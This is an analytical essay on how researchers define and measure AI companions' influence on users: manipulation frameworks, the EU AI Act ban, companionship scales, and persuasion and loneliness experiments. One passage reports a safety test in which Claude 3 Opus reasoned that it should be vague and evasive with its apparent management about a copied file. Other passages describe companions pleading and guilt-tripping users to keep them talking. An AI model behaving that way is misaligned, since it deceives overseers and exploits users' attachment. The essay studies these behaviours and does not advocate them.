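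A persuasive AI can look counterproductive when compared with a strong baseline. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini argue for one side of a policy question, an investment choice or a choice between two food supplements, while a control group read cards with one-sided arguments. In the supplement task, people who talked to Gemini when it had a goal but no instruction to manipulate were *less* likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. The researchers note that the cards worked unusually well in this task, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Gemini may well have persuaded people, but less than the cards did.

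"Without the AI" can also describe several different situations. Without her companion, Nadia might phone her sister, watch television or open a different chatbot. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) raise the same difficulty for social media feeds in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The absence of a feed's algorithm could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's algorithm or no platform at all.

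The right baseline depends on what someone has to decide. A legislator considering a ban needs to know what users would do instead, and they may well use another AI. A developer choosing between two versions of a companion should compare them with each other. If Nadia is deciding whom to talk to tonight, the baseline that matters to her is the human confidant, and the answer depends on how sensible that friend is.

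### What the 2024 definition leaves open

The definition in *Risks and protective measures for synthetic relationships* requires the AI to influence a person's "thoughts, feelings, and/or actions" but doesn't specify a baseline or a minimum size for that influence. Reading any reply gives you a thought you wouldn't otherwise have had, so taken literally, the requirement excludes almost nobody.

The influence does not have to last, because "continuing" in the definition of a synthetic relationship describes the association, not its effects. The definition would cover someone who chats with an AI companion every day for years and gets only a small lift in mood that fades within minutes.

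The "and/or" means that an effect on any one of thoughts, feelings or actions is enough, so two studies that both find "influence" may have found quite different effects. In the policy and supplement tasks, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often than the others but were more likely to act, for instance by giving up part of their bonus. A study that measured only beliefs would have ranked the countries differently from one that measured only actions.

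The definition also covers good and bad effects alike. Abbey, who says her companion Lucian helped her recover from an abusive relationship, would qualify, and so would someone whose companion had talked them out of seeing a doctor. This is useful because researchers can identify a case before deciding whether it is a good one. But it also makes the number of people in synthetic relationships a poor guide to how many of them need protection.

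Finally, the definition does not distinguish the AI's influence from its maker's. Suppose a companion recommends the premium subscription because the company instructed it to. One could isolate the company's contribution by keeping the model the same and changing the instructions. Akbulut and colleagues did something close to this when they told Gemini to use manipulative tactics in one condition and gave it only a goal in another. In the investment task, the instruction to manipulate led more people to strengthen their beliefs, but in the policy task it made no significant difference.

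### Influence by definition

If the definition of a synthetic relationship includes influence, researchers can't discover that such relationships influence people. Suppose a researcher surveys 500 users of a companion app and counts only the 100 who say it has changed them as being in synthetic relationships. She then concludes that such relationships change people, but she would have reached that conclusion whatever the app did.

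The same procedure exaggerates the size of the effect. Say the app really raises some measure of wellbeing by 10 points in those 100 people and does nothing for the other 400. Its average influence on users is 2 points, but the researcher would report 10.

Under the 2024 definition, Smith is in a synthetic relationship only if Sol has influenced him. Nobody can observe an AI's influence on a single person, so strictly speaking, nobody can know whether any given person is in such a relationship. We can only judge that it's likely, as most people would after reading about Smith.

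Researchers can avoid this circularity by identifying relationships without reference to influence, for example by how long and how often a person has talked to the AI, or whether the person thinks of it as a partner. They can then measure how much the AI influences the person, and may find no influence at all. This approach also suits experiments, because researchers have to choose participants before they know the outcome. However, some of the relationships they study won't meet the 2024 definition.

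Harold Kelley also defined a human relationship as consisting of influence. This has caused fewer problems for human relationships, presumably because few people would run a study to find out whether spouses influence each other at all, whereas whether AI influences people is one of the things people most want to know.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

El-Sayed and colleagues divide the ways an AI can influence someone into persuasion, coercion and exploitation, and divide persuasion further into rational persuasion and manipulation. Suppose the company behind Nadia's companion wants her to renew her subscription. Telling her that she used the app on 25 days last month, and that the annual plan is cheaper, would be rational persuasion, because it gives her a reason she can weigh. Telling her that the companion will be heartbroken without her would be manipulation, because it plays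 on her attachment and misrepresents what the companion is. Threatening to send her chats to her sister would be coercion. Raising her price because the company knew from its logs that she had nobody else to talk to would be exploitation.

Real messages are often harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. A message can be manipulative even if every statement in it is true. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent crashes. An appeal to emotion isn't enough to show that a message is manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body contain no new information for most smokers, but it isn't obvious that they are manipulative.

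The method also doesn't determine whether the result is good. You might give a friend good reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal, when neither of you knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore separate "process harm", which manipulation causes by interfering with a person's judgement, from "outcome harm", which can also result from honest persuasion.

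Much of what companions do isn't persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion in terms of beliefs, preferences and behaviour, whereas the 2024 definition also includes feelings. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely without persuading them of anything. But comfort can make later persuasion easier. Once a user sees an AI as a caring confidant, its apparent concern "can become a channel of influence", as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. Rapport makes people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation, and over a long association persuasion can happen in steps too small to notice.

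### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues asked whether an AI could manipulate people without any designer intending it. They found no agreed definition of manipulation, so they described four axes along which the definitions differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each is difficult to measure.

An AI has an incentive to do whatever increases its reward during training. Carroll and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of what affects what. Suppose a company trains an AI companion to keep conversations long. The companion's replies affect how attached the user becomes, and attachment affects how long the conversation lasts, which determines the reward. Because the replies affect the reward through the user's attachment, the AI has an incentive to increase attachment. A longer training horizon makes this more likely, since no system can get a person addicted in one reply.

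The diagram's usefulness depends on the choice of what to include, and it's often hard to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences. An AI may also fail to act on an incentive it has, or manipulate without one because it learned from novels and internet arguments in which people manipulate each other.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They don't mean that the system is conscious or that its designers aren't responsible. One definition they review counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and expected none of them to serve its objective better. To check this, we would need to know what the system expects and what it is trying to achieve, and a language model doesn't store either in a form that anyone can look up directly.

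Another way to test for planning is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. If a companion switches to flattery when guilt stops working on a user, and flattery has the same effect on how long the user stays, planning becomes a more plausible explanation than chance. Researchers can now also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a test in which researchers told Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs. When somebody posing as its management asked about a copied file, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should be vague and redirect their attention. This is about the most direct evidence of planning available, though the researchers had set up the conflict, and a model's written reasoning may omit things that affect its answer.

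**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed, but people can be wrong about what a system is doing, and the question may prompt them to say yes. In one experiment summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 1,506 people wrote about social media using a biased AI that suggested text. Their beliefs moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias.

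It's also unclear what a person has to be unaware of. Scott knows that Serena, his AI girlfriend, is only code, but he may not know how the company trained her or what keeps him talking. These kinds of ignorance may have different effects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective against manipulation. Exposing the tactics seems to work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw notices during the conversation that identified the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards its objective than those of people who saw no notices. Distrust may explain part of this difference, since the notices also made people see the chatbot as less reliable.

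Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. This has the same form as the definition of influence, so it has the same problem of choosing a baseline. If the baseline is the person's earlier state, any large change looks harmful, even what a reader learns from the news. A better baseline is what Carroll and colleagues call "natural shifts", the changes people would have gone through without the system. In Nadia's case, that is the fall from 60 to 50.

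But natural shifts aren't always good. If Nadia's sister really is avoiding her, the companion has kept Nadia closer to the truth. People may also grow more politically extreme on their own, and an AI that prevented this would count as moving them away from their natural path. Under a related proposal, designers would specify a "delicate state", the parts of a person that a system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods. That might work for a news feed, but it's hard to see how it could work for a companion, because people use companions to improve their mood.

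Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid the need to judge harm, but it would also mean that software that picks maths exercises to help a student learn is manipulating the student. Carroll and colleagues see more promise in asking users what they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and whether they approve of a change after it has happened. Abbey has in effect answered the first question by trying to cut her hours with Lucian. If Lucian's replies keep her talking, they work against her own goal. Asking users isn't a neutral method, though, because a companion may have influenced what its user wants.

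### Where definitions of manipulation disagree

In a much-cited 2019 definition, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. El-Sayed and colleagues, who include Susser, adapted the idea to AI. They call an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to persuade people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This definition omits intent and covertness, so a tester can apply it to a transcript without determining what the AI intended or what the user noticed.

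The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It adds that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The word "full" makes this description very broad, since hardly anyone fully understands how an advertisement or a friend affects them.

These differences matter when a person can see what is going on. Suppose Scott says goodnight and Serena replies that she will be miserable if he goes. He knows that she is code and that the message is meant to keep him talking, but he stays anyway. This probably isn't manipulation under the 2019 definition, because nothing is hidden, but it may be under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Carroll and colleagues consider covertness a likely prerequisite for manipulation. They suggest that influence a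 person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. Neither category fits nagging well, because people notice it, dislike it and give in to it even though they are free to refuse.

Manipulation is a method, so an AI can use it and fail to influence anyone. In the policy task, Akbulut and colleagues found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when they told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less belief change. This is only a correlation, and it comes from policy conversations with an AI that the participants had no history with. Guilt might work better on someone who has been talking to the same companion for a year.

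### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and each case needs its own assessment. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. First, a company must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, these techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take "a decision that they would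 not have otherwise taken". Fourth, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the decision to the harm.

The ban can apply even when nobody meant to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. According to the guidelines, which cite Carroll and colleagues, an AI may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. The guidelines exempt incidental behaviour if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so nagging can fall under it if it does enough harm.

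| Definition of manipulation | Must it be hidden? | Must it be intentional? | Must it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Likely harm to decision-making |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | At least partly | It must serve a goal | Not stated |
| Article 5(1)(a), to be prohibited | No | No | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

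Suppose a user types goodnight to her AI companion at eleven. It replies that it is frightened of being alone and asks her to stay a little longer, and she stays until two. Researchers have found manipulative tactics in real companion apps, but not in one called Flourish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes from this that such manipulation is a design choice.

The first condition is easy to meet if the company offers the app in the EU. The second probably holds too, because the plea exploits her attachment and the claim to be frightened is arguably deceptive. Saying that the model had learned to plead by itself wouldn't help the company much, particularly if the company had seen the messages and left them in.

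The third condition again depends on what would otherwise have happened. If the user often stays up until two, the plea may have changed nothing. The Act's wording suggests comparing her night with one on which the same companion simply wished her goodnight. The guidelines' discussion of deceptive chatbots instead refers to behaviour that wouldn't have happened without exposure to the AI, which would make the baseline an evening with no companion. An experiment could measure the average effect of pleading by randomly giving some users a companion that pleads and others one that doesn't. A company that ran this test on its own customers couldn't rely on the Act's exemption for product research, which doesn't cover real-world testing.

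Most pleas would fail the fourth condition, since one night of too little sleep isn't significant harm. The case would be much stronger if the pleading went on for months and the user lost her job through exhaustion, or if she was suicidal and the plea kept her from calling someone who could help. The company could be in breach before any such harm occurred, because reasonably likely harm is enough. Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals may amount to a large harm to society, and the Act mentions harm to groups. But the guidelines say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

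Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't listed, so a lonely adult with a steady income would probably have to rely on the first ban.

A plea that Article 5 doesn't prohibit may still be illegal, because the Act leaves consumer protection law in place. Paterson (2025), in *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, argues that if a companion pressures users to act against their own interests, perhaps for the company's benefit, it breaches existing rules on undue influence, undue pressure or duress. She also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI is enough, because they may disregard the warning and trust their feelings.

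## How questionnaires measure the bond

Researchers can't observe how close Chris Smith feels to Sol, so they usually ask people like him to fill in a questionnaire. But these questionnaires measure very different things. Banks and Li (2025), in *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, reviewed 71 works on companionship with machines. Only 31 defined companionship or a related idea such as friendship, love or attachment, and only four of those defined companionship itself. The 24 works that measured the bond with questionnaires used more than 50 different variables between them.

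Works often used the same term for different measures. Five covered attachment, for example. One asked people whether they felt attached to the machine. Another adapted a measure of attachment to consumer brands and asked whether the machine was irreplaceable or indispensable. A third treated attachment as part of friendship and asked about closeness and liking.

This makes it hard to combine results. Meta-analysts, who average the findings of many studies, usually convert them to a common unit first, but the conversion doesn't make the scores measure the same thing. A programmer who would miss every deadline without her coding assistant but feels no affection for it would score high on indispensability and low on closeness. Suppose one study finds that people who score high on indispensability are lonelier than others, and another finds that those who score high on closeness are less lonely.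 The average might be close to zero, even though both studies found a link with loneliness.

Banks and Li also found that researchers had adapted 28 of the measures from work on human relationships, often without checking that they worked for relationships with machines. The review is a little dated, since its search ended in October 2024 and the works it covered dealt mostly with robots and voice assistants. Researchers have since published several questionnaires designed for conversational AI.

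### Building a scale for machine companionship

Banks based one of these questionnaires on the definition of machine companionship that she and Li had proposed. She divided the definition into five facets: the connection joins two parties, the person values it for its own sake, the two sides coordinate, it unfolds over time, and it feels positive. She and a colleague wrote 54 candidate statements to cover these facets. After four experts reviewed the list, she cut it to 44. She dropped statements that didn't clearly fit a facet. She also dropped reverse-worded ones because feeling alone, for instance, isn't the exact opposite of being together.

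Every statement completed the phrase "My connection with [Name]", with the name of the respondent's own AI filled in. People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The respondents were adults who said they used text-based AI for social purposes, and they had to paste in two conversations as evidence. Banks had 467 people left after removing careless and unsuitable responses. Three-quarters named a companion that ran on a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only a fifth named one on a dedicated companion app.

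She then used factor analysis, which looks for statements whose ratings rise and fall together from person to person. If people who call their connection inspiring also tend to call it fulfilling, both answers may reflect a single underlying tendency, known as a factor. With two factors, A and B, the model for each answer is:

answer = (loading on A × person's level of A) + (loading on B × person's level of B) + remainder

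A loading shows how closely a statement is tied to a factor. Banks kept a statement only if it had a loading of at least 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.40 on any other. By the third round, 12 statements remained, in two groups.

She called the larger group "eudaimonic exchange", after the Greek word for flourishing. Its seven statements describe the connection as a purposeful exchange that is collaborative, fulfilling, inspiring, satisfying and meaningful, and that "makes me better". The five statements in the other group, "connective coordination", describe a strong bond that involves mutual care, being in each other's presence, focusing on one another and experiencing things together. Factor analysis only groups the statements, so the names are her interpretation.

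Someone who uses ChatGPT to improve their writing, and enjoys it, could agree with most of the exchange statements. The coordination statements are harder to agree with unless the AI feels like company. Respondents did rate exchange higher, at 5.32 on average against 4.25 for coordination. But the two scores correlated at 0.70, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

Banks repeated the survey with 249 new people. Their answers fitted the two factors reasonably well, and much better than a single factor, although one standard measure of fit was mediocre. The two factors were even more strongly correlated this time, at 0.77.

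The 12 statements do not cover all five of the original facets. Only one comes from the facet about valuing the connection for its own sake, and none comes from the facet about time. As a result, somebody who met their companion last week can get the same score as somebody who has talked to theirs for three years.

### Results that went against expectations

Researchers test whether a new scale measures what it should by checking whether it correlates with other measures as their theory predicts. If people value companionship for its own sake, those with high exchange scores should care less about how useful the AI is. Banks found that they cared much more. People with high coordination scores did care less about usefulness, but only when she compared people with the same exchange score.

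This is one reason she thinks the definition of machine companionship may have to allow for self-interest. But the result may be partly due to the sample, because most respondents were describing an assistant they could also use for work.

Neither score was associated with how long ago the respondent had created the companion. However, one respondent reported an implausibly old companion, at 533 months, or more than 44 years. That answer accounts for over half of the variation in the companions' reported ages, so it could easily have hidden a real association.

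How much companionship people felt with an AI barely predicted how lonely they were. In the first sample, people with higher exchange scores were slightly less lonely, but in the second, neither score was associated with loneliness.

### Measures borrowed from human relationships

The other common measures come mainly from research on people, and they involve different assumptions about the AI.

| Measure | What people report | Assumption about the AI |
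|---|---|---|
| Overlapping circles | Which of seven pairs of circles best shows themselves and the AI | It is a distinct "other" |
| Love scales | Intimacy, passion and commitment, including help in times of need | It can act as a partner |
| Short loneliness scale | How often they lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated | None |
| Yang and Oshio's attachment scale | Need for reassurance from the AI, and discomfort with closeness to it | It can give or fail to give comfort |
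| Machine companionship scale | Agreement that the connection "involves mutual care" | It can take part in caring |
| Mind perception scale | Agreement that the AI can feel pleasure, fear or joy | None, since this is the question |

Arthur Aron and his colleagues introduced the overlapping circles in 1992 to measure how far people include someone else in their sense of self. The drawings are easy to apply to AI because they don't mention feelings. But people can also include nature, God or a brand in their sense of self, so a large overlap doesn't show that someone regards the AI as a partner.

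The circles people choose don't always match the labels they use. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed the answers of the 467 people and sorted them into five groups by their pattern of answers. Members of the least bonded group chose circles that didn't overlap, yet 28% of them had described their AI as a friend, partner, spouse or sibling. A survey that asked only about the AI's role would have counted these people as having a close bond.

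Love scales usually follow Robert Sternberg's theory that love consists of intimacy, passion and commitment. In Banks and Li's review, four of the seven works that measured intimacy used versions of this theory. Questions about help in times of need are ambiguous when the partner is software. If Smith agrees that Sol is there for him, he might mean that Sol wants to help, or only that ChatGPT replies at three in the morning.

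The short loneliness scale has a similar problem, even though it doesn't mention AI. A man who lives alone and talks to Replika every night has to decide whether he "lacks companionship". If he counts Replika as company, his loneliness score may fall without any change in his contact with people. Some would call that a real improvement, since loneliness is a feeling. A researcher who wants to know whether he is isolated should also ask how often he sees other people.

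Sahandi and Banks found that group membership explained 34% of the variation in how far people's need for closeness and care was satisfied, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. They suggest that AI can meet immediate relational needs without resolving a wider disconnection from people. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. The closeness and care questions were about the effect of *interacting with the AI*, while the loneliness questions were about life in general. People who had just agreed that they shared a strong bond with their AI were likely to say that it made them feel close, so the bond questions overlap in content with the closeness and care questions.

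Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University based their scale on attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their carers. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* reports that they ran two pilot studies and a main study. Yang told the magazine that generative AI now offers people information and also a sense of security, which attachment theory considers one basis for secure relationships. The scale, published in 2025, has two dimensions, attachment anxiety and avoidance. People high in anxiety want emotional reassurance from AI and worry that its responses will be inadequate, while those high in avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness to AI and keep their distance.

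Both dimensions describe a style of relating, so neither score measures how strong a bond is. Avoidance is also harder to interpret with an AI than between people. A husband who never confides in his wife may have difficulty with closeness, but somebody who never confides in ChatGPT may simply think of it as software.

### Does the AI have to seem to have a mind?

Even in the most bonded of the five groups, the average rating for whether the AI could have feelings and other experiences was 3.94, just below the midpoint of the scale. This is surprising because agreeing that a connection involves "mutual care" would seem to require believing that the AI can care. Sahandi and Banks conclude that deep companionship doesn't require people to see the AI as a being that feels. Scott, who knows that his girlfriend Serena is code, would be an example. The average isn't conclusive, though, because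 half the group could believe in the AI's feelings while half don't. It was also far above the least bonded group's 1.13, so stronger bonds did tend to go with more belief that the AI could feel.

An experiment can test whether the belief comes first. Banks and Li reported one in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (October 2026). They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs and a museum, only two of whom regularly used an AI companion. Each participant read a short description of a Replika companion called Jackie. A random half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", while the others read that it was engineered to simulate social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it". Participants then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes and rated its potential as a companion on an adapted version of the machine companionship scale.

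People who had read about a mind gave Jackie higher ratings for coordination (p = 0.04, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the descriptions had no effect). Their ratings for exchange did not differ significantly from the other group's. Scores were low overall, so reading about a mind seems only to have made people less sceptical.

It isn't certain that belief in a mind raised the ratings for connection. When participants later chose between describing Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity and as a sophisticated program, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The description that gave Jackie a mind also mentioned a warm personality and "meaningful social connections", which alone could have raised the ratings. A better test would keep the warmth the same in both descriptions and change only the claim about the mind.

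Banks and Li also asked participants beforehand what they thought AI in general could do. Those who believed AI could feel tended to rate Jackie higher for coordination, while those who believed it could think and plan tended to rate Jackie higher for exchange. This makes sense, because you might want feelings in a companion and intelligence in someone who helps you improve. But participants already held these beliefs, so a general liking for technology could have influenced both sets of answers.

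The link between seeing AI as able to think and rating Jackie highly for exchange also looked stronger among people who found their lives meaningful, but this result is very tentative. It was the largest of eight such patterns the researchers tested and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

### Attachment or addiction?

Researchers also disagree about whether to describe strong bonds with AI as attachments, addictions or neither. In psychology, an attached person seeks the other's company, turns to them for comfort, draws security from them and suffers when they are apart.

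Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents Julian De Freitas's case for the term "attachment". He argues that people become attached to pets, celebrities and objects as well as to each other, and that an AI companion responds personally, is always available and carries little risk of rejection. In one study the institute describes, Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

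This is good evidence that companion users feel close to their AI, but not that they seek it out when upset or suffer when they can't reach it. Some experiments measure self-reported distress at separation, or record whether people choose to say goodbye to an AI. These measures are closer to what attachment theory describes.

A questionnaire with "attachment" in its name may also measure other things. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. It covers emotional closeness, moral regard for the AI, and social substitution, which means turning to AI in place of human contact. Because the total score includes social substitution, using it to test whether attachment makes people withdraw from others would be partly circular. Researchers could avoid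 this by using only the closeness items. Hartanto told Research@SMU (2026) that without valid measures it is hard to know whether one is studying attachment, dependency, liking, trust or general use of technology.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that researchers either adapt addiction scales from those for smartphones, social media and the internet or write their own. Typical symptoms are craving, withdrawal and a loss of other interests. The review warns that such scales may confuse emotional with functional dependence. For example, the programmer with the coding assistant might well feel anxious if it stopped working the night before a deadline, just as an accountant would without a spreadsheet.

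Some studies also confuse attachment with addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another scoping review, covers eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Three measured dependence as emotional attachment. The other five used an addiction framework even though they were examining attachment.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They argue that heavy use isn't enough to justify the label, which requires convincing evidence of impaired control, distress and harm to daily functioning. They consider the existing research too weak to provide that evidence, and they worry about treating an ordinary habit as an illness.

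The case for the term "addiction" comes largely from users who apply it to themselves. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research by Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, who thinks chatbot design may be partly to blame. Neuroscience News reports that her team examined 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or feared they might be. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or saw their work and relationships suffer.

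The posts describe the kinds of harm that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues want to see evidence of, so they are a good reason to investigate further. They can't establish how common the problem is, because the team selected posts in which people were already worried about addiction. AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. Some of the posts described endless rounds of questions and answers rather than companionship. A student may be unable to stop asking a chatbot about Roman history without feeling any bond with it, and a widow who is strongly attached to her companion and says goodnight to it every evening may have no trouble controlling her use.

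It makes sense to measure the emotional bond and problematic use separately, so that researchers can test whether people with stronger bonds have more trouble stopping. A survey covered by PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* used one questionnaire for the strength of the bond and another for problematic use, with items such as trying and failing to cut back. Hours of use can't show this because, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, similar amounts of use can mean casual enjoyment for one person and a main source of comfort for another.

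### From a felt bond to influence

All these questionnaires measure the bond as the person feels it. That can help researchers decide who counts as having a relationship with an AI, but it doesn't show that the AI has influenced those people. Smith would presumably agree that his connection with Sol "makes me better", but that would only restate his account.

Including this statement in the companionship scale also makes the scale harder to use for studying influence. If people with high exchange scores tend to say that AI has improved their lives, that is partly because they answered nearly the same question twice. Researchers need an outcome they can measure separately from the bond, such as debt, sleep or time spent with friends.

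The companionship scale can't provide a baseline for comparing people who have an AI with people who don't, because people without one have no name to put in "My connection with [Name]". That comparison needs an outcome that everyone can report. Researchers can still use the scale to compare two AIs, or one AI under two descriptions, as in the experiment with Jackie. Asking the same people again six months later would show whether the bond or the change came first, but only random assignment can rule out that something else, such as a divorce, caused both.

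Even then, the experiment would show the influence of the AI and not of the bond. Smith's debts may have shrunk because Sol gave him sensible advice about money, which he might also have followed from a chatbot he felt nothing for. To separate the two, researchers would have to give everyone the same advice and vary only how companionable the AI is.

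## Experiments with brief conversations

The most direct way to measure an AI's influence is to randomly assign some people to a conversation of perhaps 15 minutes and others to a comparison condition, then measure what both groups think, feel or do. A clear difference between the groups is the AI's influence relative to that comparison. But most participants have never talked to that AI before and won't again, so by the 2024 definition they aren't in a synthetic relationship, and the results show how an AI influences people who are new to it.

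### Political opinions

Opinions are probably the easiest outcome to quantify. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. A control group also rated the statements but had no persuasive conversation.

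The conversations lasted an average of nine minutes and moved opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. A group that would otherwise have averaged 40 would have ended up at about 49. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message that participants only read.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, the researchers asked for their opinions again and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation. We can't infer from this what happens to someone who talks to the same AI every evening, since repetition might add to the effect or the person might tire of the AI's arguments.

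Knowing people well and listening to them, as an AI companion might, did little to make the models more persuasive here. Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.43 points. Telling them to draw out the participant's views before arguing made them less persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but it also made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others, so some of what looked like rational persuasion rested on false claims.

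These results don't settle whether intimacy makes an AI more persuasive. The models had information such as the participant's age, party and reasons for their initial opinion, whereas Sol has had at least a year of conversations with Chris Smith, who has come to trust it.

The control group also can't show whether a human would have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses human persuaders as a tougher baseline. They included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

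In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues tested a biased writing assistant, an early demonstration that an AI can change opinions without arguing. Ventura and Köbis count this study among the "snapshots of one-time interactions" that they consider inadequate for studying lasting relationships.

### Loneliness

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to different 15-minute activities. Some talked to Jessie, a GPT-3 chatbot that the researchers had told to be creative and very talkative. Others exchanged messages with another participant, watched YouTube, or did nothing, with no devices, people or pets around. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after.

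The last column of the table shows the chatbot group's change minus each comparison group's change. A negative number means the chatbot did more to reduce loneliness.

| Condition | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change | Chatbot's effect against this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | +0.3 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | −3.7 |
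| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | −11.7 |

Loneliness in the chatbot group fell by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and researchers usually call an effect of this size small. Talking to another person had almost the same effect (d = 0.24).

The chatbot's advantage is largest when compared with doing nothing, partly because sitting alone without a phone made people lonelier. YouTube is a more realistic baseline, since lonely people at home can usually at least watch something. The gap between the chatbot and YouTube is only 3.7 points and may be due to chance. The fall in loneliness was statistically significant with the chatbot and narrowly missed significance with YouTube (p = 0.064), but that can easily happen when two activities work equally well.

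The groups were also small, with between 37 and 58 people in each. The researchers had recruited 601 people and excluded about half of them for failing comprehension checks. Most of those excluded had missed one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included them. A bigger worry is that the groups' loneliness already differed by up to nine points at the start, which is more than the chatbot's effect.

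The human conversation partner was a stranger doing a paid online task, so the experiment doesn't show that talking to a chatbot is as good as spending an evening with a friend.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which people talked to the same chatbot every day, while a control group didn't use it. Their 2024 draft describes a consistent reduction in loneliness over the week. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), more cautiously describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Someone could feel better for an hour each evening and be just as lonely by the following afternoon, with no lasting improvement. In an abstract reposted as beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Li and colleagues also treat the effect of repeated daily use as unclear, even though brief conversations help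 immediately.

### Closeness to an unseen partner

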